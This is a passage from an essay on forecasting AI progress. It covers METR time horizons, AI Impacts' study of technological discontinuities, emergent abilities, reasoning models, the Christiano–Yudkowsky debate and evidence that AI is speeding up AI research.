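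The weakness in judgement would make sense if AI improves fastest where developers can score success automatically, since they can't score a choice of research direction that way. METR's earlier comparison, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), found that time horizons doubled every two to six months in other kinds of intellectual work, so growth isn't confined to software. The horizons themselves differ greatly, though, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

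OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these figures, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests. But the October figure is much lower than the 16 hours or more that METR had measured for Mythos Preview months earlier.

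The same calculation gives a very different result at 80% success, where the horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These values are only a hint, because they lie well outside the measured range and depend on two data points for each month, but they agree with the slow growth at 80% success that Naam reported. METR expects the 50% and 80% horizons to grow at similar rates, as they have on its tests. If that isn't true of real work, a date for 50% success is little help in predicting when people can stop checking the results.

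### Biological anchors

In one older forecast, the target was almost unknown. For *Biological Anchors*, the compute-based model mentioned earlier, Ajeya Cotra considered several estimates of the computing power needed to train transformative AI. The lowest, about 10^24 operations, was based on the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The highest, about 10^41, was based on all the computation performed by the brains of our evolutionary ancestors.

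If the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year, the 17 orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors amount to 28 years. Careful work on chip prices and budgets can't narrow a range that wide. The central date of around 2050 depended mostly on how much weight Cotra gave each anchor, and in 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test such models as thoroughly as they would a climate model, by varying the assumptions and comparing predictions with results. Outsiders have difficulty even linking compute to time horizons, because few systems have public figures for both. Costa found only seven that do.

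The range of targets people propose for the time horizon looks manageable by comparison. Ten work-years is 120 times as long as a work-month. That is seven doublings, or about two and a half years at 131 days each, which is still a big difference for anyone making plans.

### Why extrapolate at all

The best argument for trend lines is their record against the alternatives. In the persuasion tournament described earlier, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and both experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Such a rule also isn't biased by career concerns or by the feeling that a large number must be implausible.

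In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours to allow for a recent speed-up, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Less than two months later, after Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative, even though she had set her horizon estimate above the trend.

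The original trend was also too slow. METR reported that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the first paper. A seven-month doubling time would have produced only a 2.4-fold increase, and the four-month doubling time that the researchers had noted as a possibility would have produced a 4.8-fold increase. The long-run trend therefore underestimated horizons by more than a factor of two in under a year, though a forecast of no progress would have underestimated them by a factor of about six.

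Large measurement errors also change extrapolated dates surprisingly little. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would be too wide to be useful in most fields, but it moves the projected date of the work-month by only 16 months. By comparison, two ways of asking about the same event in the 2023 researcher survey gave dates 69 years apart. The effect stays this small only while growth is exponential, and the 16 months don't include uncertainty about whether a month-long test task resembles a month of someone's job.

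People can also check a trend line's predictions along the way. Starting from Opus 4.6, the three doubling times imply a horizon of roughly 156, 68 or 38 hours at the end of 2026. Those values are far enough apart for METR to tell which is closest, provided its new tasks are long enough and it has timed people doing them.

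## How often technologies jump ahead of their trend

The history of technology gives some idea of how often inventions break trends, although a trend line can't show when the next one will. Critics of AI forecasts often treat that limitation as decisive. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, which also runs the large researcher surveys, searched for inventions that had put a technology far ahead of its earlier trend. It calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures its size in years.

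### Measuring a jump

Suppose a measure of some technology rises by 5 points a year, and then one invention adds 40. At the old rate that gain would have taken eight years, so the invention is worth eight years of progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* also subtracts the time since the last record, because some progress was due anyway:

size of jump = (gain since last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since last record

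If the last record was a year old, the jump is seven years. The study recorded only jumps of at least ten years, so it would have left this one out. It classifies jumps of at least a hundred years as large.

Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres. At the earlier rate, a 500-metre gain would have taken about 132 years. It took two, so the bridge was about 130 years ahead of the trend.

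How far a technology jumps ahead of its trend depends on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The faster version of the AI 2027 timeline model also reaches infinity at a fixed date, and almost no advance could count as a jump ahead of a curve like that.

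### What the search found

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions, including some from friends, from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, and from image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. It also offered the public rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples, as Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported. The team had to drop many suggestions because it couldn't find data.

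AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the team last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of them had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. Many of these trends were so noisy or sparse that a big departure wasn't very surprising, so a researcher judged which jumps were clear breaks from a well-established trend. Ten events passed that test and were worth at least a century of progress:

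- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor discovered in 1987

Grace made the judgements herself. She expects errors in the details but would be surprised if correcting them changed the list by more than three events.

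Gradual progress can produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes improved steadily from 1903, but they couldn't hold the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks an observer could have foreseen the missile's jump in the same way. Anyone who watched only the record for crossing the ocean would have had no warning, but rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and a rocket has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent.

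### The bomb and the drug

Nuclear weapons were the largest jump among the modern events on that list. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Over roughly a thousand years, inventors had raised the best rating from about 0.5 to 2. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, rated around 4,500.

Going from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. At that pace, the roughly 11 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken roughly 5,600 years, though the inputs are rounded. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gets about 7,000 years, and more than 3,000 with the other trends it tried. It attributes the jump to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

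The jump disappears when explosives are compared by cost. In 2014 dollars, an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. Including development costs, spread over the bombs built by 1946, raises the bomb's figure to $111,000. The comparison favors TNT, because its price leaves out casings and everything else a conventional weapon needs, and AI Impacts calls the evidence weak. Still, someone forecasting the price of explosive power would have had no obvious reason to be surprised in 1945.

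AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the measures people care about most tend to improve smoothly, because people search hardest for improvements on them and usually find many small ones. This is plausible, but it would have been a poor guide to the effects of the bomb. An aeroplane can carry only so much weight, so the bomb's greater power per kilogram changed warfare even though explosions had not become cheaper.

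Penicillin was a famous breakthrough, but it didn't produce a jump in the trends for American syphilis deaths or reported cases. Doctors first gave it to a patient in 1941, American firms were mass-producing it by 1944, and it soon became the standard treatment for syphilis. The largest sudden fall in deaths equalled only five years of earlier progress, and it came around 1940, two years before the country had produced enough penicillin to treat ten people. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the drop in any single year never exceeded four years of progress.

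The older treatment for syphilis, a course of arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90% of patients who finished it. But it took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days, so nearly everyone could finish it. This was its main advantage, and comparing cure rates among patients who finished each treatment would not reveal it, much as test scores don't show whether people can use an AI system at work.

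This example has weaknesses too. The figures for cases begin in 1941, so there is hardly any earlier trend to compare them with. AI Impacts finds the early fall in deaths strange and admits it may have misunderstood something. It also studied only syphilis, and penicillin may have caused a jump in treating some other infection.

### From a collection to a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a clear jump to at least a century ahead of trend. On average, each trend had about one such jump per thousand years. This rate isn't a reliable base rate for AI, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped. It therefore calls its results a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

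The true rate could be far lower. If only one technological trend in five resembled those in the collection, and the rest never jumped, the rate across all trends would be 0.02% a year instead of 0.1%. The one-in-five figure is invented, and finding the real one would require studying trends chosen at random.

The estimate depends even more on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one large jump in fifteen years is about 1.5%. But the study also found that 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps. With one new data point a year, that gives a 19% chance over the same fifteen years. The two figures differ because historical records are often decades apart. AI benchmarks produce new records every few months, and it isn't obvious whether measuring more often should make jumps more frequent.

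Large jumps are also harder to achieve in a fast-moving field when they are measured in years of progress. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months over the long run, so a ten-year jump would take 17 doublings, an increase of more than 100,000 times. If the horizon grew tenfold overnight, forecasters would have to redo most of their work, but the increase would count as a jump of just under two years. AI could therefore surprise everyone without qualifying for the collection. Neither of the collection's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, contains a ten-year jump.

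The rate of progress after a jump may matter more than the size of the jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace describes the link between jumps and rate changes as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who treats a jump as a one-off and assumes progress will return to its old rate will usually underestimate later progress.

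### Arguments that discovery can't be predicted

Some critics think that no collection of cases could help predict discoveries, because discoveries are unpredictable in principle. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the course of history depends partly on what people will know in future, and that anyone who could say what scientists will discover would already have discovered it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with a Stone Age person who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the person describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents it.

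This rules out predicting the full content of a discovery, but not estimating how often discoveries occur. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. People can also predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work, as H. G. Wells did with the atomic bombs in his 1914 novel. Popper himself accepted that some kinds of social prediction are possible.

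His argument is a stronger objection to forecasts that require details of the missing discovery. Compute-based models, for example, require an estimate of how much processing power will be needed by an algorithm that no one has found yet.

The economist Frank Knight raised a different problem in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He called measurable chances "risk" and unmeasurable ones "uncertainty". A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. But a business decision may be so unlike any earlier one that there are no similar cases to count. On this view, giving an AI breakthrough a 30% chance treats an uncertainty as if it were a risk.

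Knight was right that such a number rests on less evidence than the champagne maker's. However, whether an event is unique depends on how people describe it. Nobody had built a nuclear weapon before 1945, but inventors had often made better explosives, and AI Impacts could count jumps across many technologies. Forecasters can also show skill at predicting events without precedent. Most questions in the persuasion tournament were about events that would happen only once, and the experts and superforecasters still did far better than the public. But those questions were mostly short-range, so the results are little evidence of skill at predicting a breakthrough twenty years away.

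In *The Black Swan* (2007), the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb described events with three features. They lie outside normal expectations, they have an extreme effect, and people afterwards invent explanations that make them seem predictable. The first feature depends on the observer. In Taleb's example, a butcher feeds a turkey every day until Thanksgiving, when its slaughter is a complete surprise to the turkey but not to the butcher.

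AI Impacts' cases suggest that jumps ahead of trend and large practical effects often occur separately. The George Washington Bridge was far outside its trend but didn't transform the world, and the *Great Eastern* lost money for years. Penicillin transformed medicine without a jump in the syphilis figures. Large, clear jumps also accounted for only 14% of the total progress in an average trend, even though AI Impacts chose the trends for their jumps. This is some evidence against the idea that rare leaps account for most technological progress, although these measures don't capture each invention's effect on society.

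The label is also hard to use in advance. If people can recognise a black swan only afterwards, forecasters can learn from the concept that their lists of possible events are incomplete, but not how likely the missing events are. Taleb recommends preparing for surprises instead of predicting them. His point about hindsight is easier to test, because historians can read what people wrote before the event.

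### Moonshine

Nuclear energy is the usual example of an unpredicted breakthrough. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who expected to use atomic energy were "talking moonshine". Within days or weeks, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

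Rutherford had a good reason. In 1932 two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each hit released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit their target that the experimenters used far more energy than they got back.

Rutherford's claim was also more careful than the legend suggests. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as limiting it to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". At least one newspaper report left this out. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a wire report printed in New Zealand two days after the speech, told readers that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. But in another version of the speech, printed in a 1939 biography, Rutherford added that he thought people were unlikely ever to get commercially useful energy from the atom.

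Szilard, who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his account, he was crossing a London street when the traffic light changed and he realized that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split atom could split two more. After eighty doublings, the number of atoms splitting would reach about 10^24, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

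In the popular version of the story, Szilard refuted Rutherford the next day. The historian Jardine writes in *A Point of View* that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one, he had the idea on 12 September, as soon as he read the report. In the other, he puzzled over it for weeks and found the answer in early October. Jardine thinks October is more plausible but calls this surmise.

Szilard also didn't know of any element that could sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, partly because a published value for the mass of helium was wrong, and the patent he applied for in 1934 didn't identify a material that would work. Few physicists were interested. Scientists didn't discover that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938, and the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the first working chain reaction to 2 December 1942.

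The bomb fits Taleb's first mark poorly. Badash and colleagues document four decades of public discussion of atomic energy before fission. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy warned that the earth might be a store of explosives waiting for a detonator, and newspapers that year claimed that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. Scientists had imagined releasing atomic energy for years, but the discovery of fission still shocked them.

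This episode shows that an eminent expert can dismiss something that is nine years away, so such a dismissal shouldn't be treated as certain. But one episode can't show how often experts make this mistake. People retell this one because Rutherford turned out to be wrong, and they have little reason to retell dismissals that held up.

Someone who predicted every January from 1903 that nobody would release atomic energy at will within the next ten years would have been right thirty times, up to 1932, and then wrong ten times in a row. That is a 75% success rate, but all the failures came in the decade when a correct forecast would have been most useful. The enthusiasts of 1903 were also wrong, because they expected atomic energy about forty years too early.

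### A rate for surprises

Forecasters can reply that they don't need to know what the next breakthrough will be. They can give breakthroughs a yearly rate, *r*, as an insurer does for fires. Suppose breakthroughs arrive independently and at a constant rate. If a forecaster cuts *T* years into many tiny intervals and multiplies together the chances that nothing happens in each, the chance of no breakthrough at all is *e*^(−*rT*). So

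chance of at least one = 1 − *e*^(−*rT*)

| Yearly rate | Within 5 years | Within 15 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 2% | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 10% | 39% | 78% | 95% |

This is more honest than a bare trend line, which gives surprises no chance, and it doesn't break Popper's rule because it doesn't predict what the discovery will be. A forecaster who agrees with Ge and colleagues that METR's exponential depends on new breakthroughs can also state how often they must arrive, an assumption that a bare trend line leaves implicit.

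But the forecast date now depends on a speculative choice of *r*. If AGI needs one more breakthrough and would follow it immediately, the median wait is 0.69 ÷ *r*, which is 35 years if *r* is 2% a year and seven years if it is 10%.

Past breakthroughs give only a rough estimate of how often to expect new ones. Suppose a forecaster counts three breakthroughs in the past thirty years that put a technology ahead of its trend, which suggests a rate of 10% a year. With so few events, the standard 95% interval for the rate runs from about 2% to 29% a year, so the chance of another within fifteen years could be anywhere from 27% to 99%. Another forecaster might count one breakthrough or six, because people disagree about what qualifies. If a particular breakthrough hasn't happened in the seventy years since AI became a named field, the same kind of calculation excludes only rates above about 4%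 a year, which still allows up to a 47% chance that it happens in the next fifteen years.

Waiting for evidence doesn't help much either. Fifteen years without a breakthrough would be only about 3.3 times as likely at a rate of 2% a year as at 10%.

The rate may not be constant. If it started at 2% a year and doubled every five years as more people and money entered the field, the chance of a jump within fifteen years would be 64%, compared with 26% at a constant rate. The historical cases don't support such an increase as a general rule, though it sounds reasonable for AI. Grace found no obvious increase in the frequency of jumps since 1800. Seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused clear jumps of at least ten years of progress had happened by 1960, although research grew enormously afterwards.

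Forecasters also need to estimate how often technologies stall, because adjusting a trend only for breakthroughs always moves the predicted date earlier. Nobody built anything taller than the great pyramids for nearly 4,000 years, and it took forty years for a ship to exceed the *Great Eastern* on many measures. The first transatlantic cable worked for about a month in 1858, and then messages went by ship again for eight years.

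If breakthroughs and stalls each have a rate of 5% a year, then over fifteen years there is a 39% chance that a breakthrough comes first, the same chance that a stall does, and a 22% chance that neither happens. If the stall rate is 1% instead, the chance that a breakthrough comes first rises to 49%. AI Impacts' collection gives little help in choosing between the two stall rates, because the team looked for jumps and didn't count stalls.

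## Whether sudden gains in AI could have been foreseen

Some aspects of AI progress are predictable. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute. Its formula implies that ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used no more than a thousandth of its compute. But customers care about whether a model can add numbers or repair a program, and abilities like these can appear much more abruptly than loss falls.

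### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, which means it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems, and adding compute made almost no difference until the score rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

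Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often creates the apparent jump in ability. A sum, for example, usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a task requires ten correct steps and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
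|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten steps that must all be right, accuracy per step can improve steadily from 50% to 80% while the score for the whole task stays low. Improving from 90% to 99% per step then raises the score from 35% to 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement looked smooth. More than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules that give no credit for near misses.

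This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter in practice. Someone who needs all ten steps done correctly goes from a tool that usually fails to one that usually works. Forecasters can try to predict the change by measuring accuracy per step, but on long tasks a small error in that measurement produces a large error in the forecast. With 100 steps, 97% accuracy per step gives a 5% chance of success, and 99% gives 37%. Real systems may do better because they can correct some of their mistakes.

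Scoring also doesn't explain every sudden gain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that give partial credit.

Researchers have had some success predicting abilities before they appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. By varying the amount of extra training, they could estimate when a model without it would acquire the ability. The method worked for models trained with up to about four times as much compute, a small increase in a field where compute grows several-fold a year.

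Later results were less encouraging. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that performance followed a simple predictable pattern in only 39% of the cases they examined. Luck can also make a gain look sudden. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. Only some runs learned a skill, and larger models were more likely to learn it. A developer who trains one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of learning the skill had risen gradually.

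### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. The company had trained it to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and it performed better when it reasoned for longer. Until then, most forecasts of AI progress had focused on the compute used to train models, not the compute used when they answer.

Some people had expected gains from longer thinking. Noam Brown, who built champion poker programs, had found that letting a poker program think for about 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found that a Hex program trained with ten times more compute needed about 15 times less compute during play to play equally well. Brown joined OpenAI in 2023 and said publicly that he wanted to make such methods work beyond games. In June 2024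 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that longer thinking could bring gains as large as those from an enormous increase in training.

A well-informed forecaster could therefore have named the method in advance. Predicting when it would work on ordinary language was much harder, because most questions people ask don't have an outcome as clear as a win in a game.

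Forecasters who extended the trend missed the change in pace, though their error was small at first. Ho and colleagues extended the trend on their combined benchmark scale from September 2024, which they chose as the worst possible moment for such a forecast. The forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a new record on the scale that year was a reasoning model.

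The change looked far larger on ARC-AGI-1, a famous test made up of puzzles with coloured grids. The scores of OpenAI's ordinary language models had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute.

AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, so the size of o3's jump depends heavily on which earlier systems it is compared with. Earlier language models had gained about 1.25 points a year, so o3's 71-point gain would have taken them 57 years. o3 arrived seven months after GPT-4o. But specialised programs in a public competition had already raised the best score from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, and at that rate o3's further 20 points would have taken less than a year. The comparison isn't exact, since the competition used other hidden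 puzzles and allowed little compute. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public examples, and the o3 that customers received in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 53% at medium effort.

### A jump, a bend or the old trend

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. Someone who had extended the old pace for two years would have expected a gain of about 16 points, compared with about 30 at the new pace. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration of 40%, which Epoch AI dates to October 2024.

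The April date is odd because it falls five months before o1-preview. Ho and colleagues found a change in the same month, when progress on their scale rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase. But when they tested their method on invented data in which progress never sped up, it still detected a doubling of the pace 38% of the time on average. If a forecaster initially thought a doubling was as likely as not, and the method never missed a real one, a detection would raise the probability only to 72% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38)). The result of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold for a detection, so on its own it was suggestive at best.

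Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later provided better evidence. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A separate straight line for reasoning models described the data best, starting higher than the line for other models and rising two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

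WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, was the exception. It had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone undetected. But the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

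The initial jump was small by historical standards. According to Epoch AI, the index rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 142.7 for the full o1 in December. That gain of about six points took three months instead of the nine it would have taken at the old pace of 8 points a year, so o1 was about half a year early. The faster growth that followed mattered more, because a forecaster who kept using the old rate fell further behind every year.

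Over a longer period, reasoning models can even look like a continuation of the earlier trend. Ge and colleagues note that the single exponential curve METR fitted to data since 2019 explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of leading models' time horizons. However, horizons grew from seconds to hours over those years, and a line can fit such a wide range very well even if the growth rate changed recently.

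The forum post *General capability* objects that the size of a point on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. An increase from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same improvement as one from 85 to 100. If the post is right, "twice as fast" partly reflects the choice of scale. The forecaster was still wrong, because the old trend line underestimated later scores on that same scale.

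### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI, have argued for years about whether it will arrive gradually or abruptly. Christiano put the gradual view in measurable terms in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this "gradual" change would be very fast, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

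Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely useful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable. Investors will then spend heavily on improving it, leaving few large, easy gains. Yudkowsky responds with the example of human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and work in much the same way, but only humans have developed the technology to reach the Moon. He argues that a modest further change in AI might similarly produce a huge difference in what it can do.

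Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas engineers do select AI systems for usefulness, so usefulness should improve more smoothly. This reply is good if developers already know which improvements matter, but weaker if the important one is something nobody has thought to try.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find short-term events on which their forecasts differed. After a debate in late 2021, they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

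Neither outcome could have done much to settle which man was right. AI's success was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast (16%) as under Christiano's (8%), so an observer who had thought both men equally likely to be right should have moved to 67% for Yudkowsky. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 92% to 84% in Christiano's favour, and the observer should have moved only to 52% for Christiano.

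Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But under his rule for picking the hardest problem, problem 3 counted instead because of the subjects involved, and the systems didn't solve it. They also took up to three days on some problems, far longer than the contest allows. In 2025 the gold-standard systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both failed on problem 6, so this forecast held up.

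Progress toward gold was also fairly gradual. DeepMind's 2024 systems scored one point below the gold threshold, a year before AI reached it. An 8% forecast in 2021 was too low, but someone who updated it in 2024 need not have been surprised. Yudkowsky's main claim is about much more capable AI, and so far neither of Christiano's doublings of world output has happened.

### AI that speeds up AI research

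Much of the current discussion is about whether AI itself might cause a break in the trend. As 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains, if AI does much of a developer's coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner still. This is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), though METR (2026) warns that people define the term very differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company wrote that it was "not there yet".

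Progress speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each new generation makes research 1.5 times as fast. The table shows how long later generations take if each also needs more work than the last.

| Work needed, compared with the last generation | Next generation | The one after | The one after that |
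|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.8 times | 14.4 months | 17.3 months | 20.7 months |

AI makes researchers faster in every row, but development times shrink only in the top row. Evidence that AI helps researchers therefore doesn't show that the process will sustain itself.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or unlimited growth in finite time, within six years. The result assumes full automation of software research, which companies have not reached.

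However, the measured speed-up has grown. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. The figure for its Haiku 5.5 model was about 1.7. In November, after an investigation at the company, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, so the three figures don't show that progress accelerated within a few weeks.

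METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, the company would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. If the speed-up is only 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's overall range, AI would be adding about a quarter of the old pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains redactions, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two of METR's reasons for doubt that don't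 depend on the redactions: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

Anthropic staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls, where users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, but even if the figure is accurate, the overall pace of progress may only have doubled. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the other 45% takes as long as before, the total time halves. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, progress would be only 2.2 times as fast.

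Figures from OpenAI also show people doing the parts of AI research that AI can't. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed without help in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. The researchers who trained GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). One researcher's main idea began to work well only after the assistant suggested a change. These accounts are a small sign that AI is contributing more to its own development, but they come from a handful of interviews at a company with an interest in the answer.

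People disagree about how fast AI will progress. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts progress closer to a straight line, because adding more agents and compute increases repetition and waste. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and has little confidence in that conclusion.

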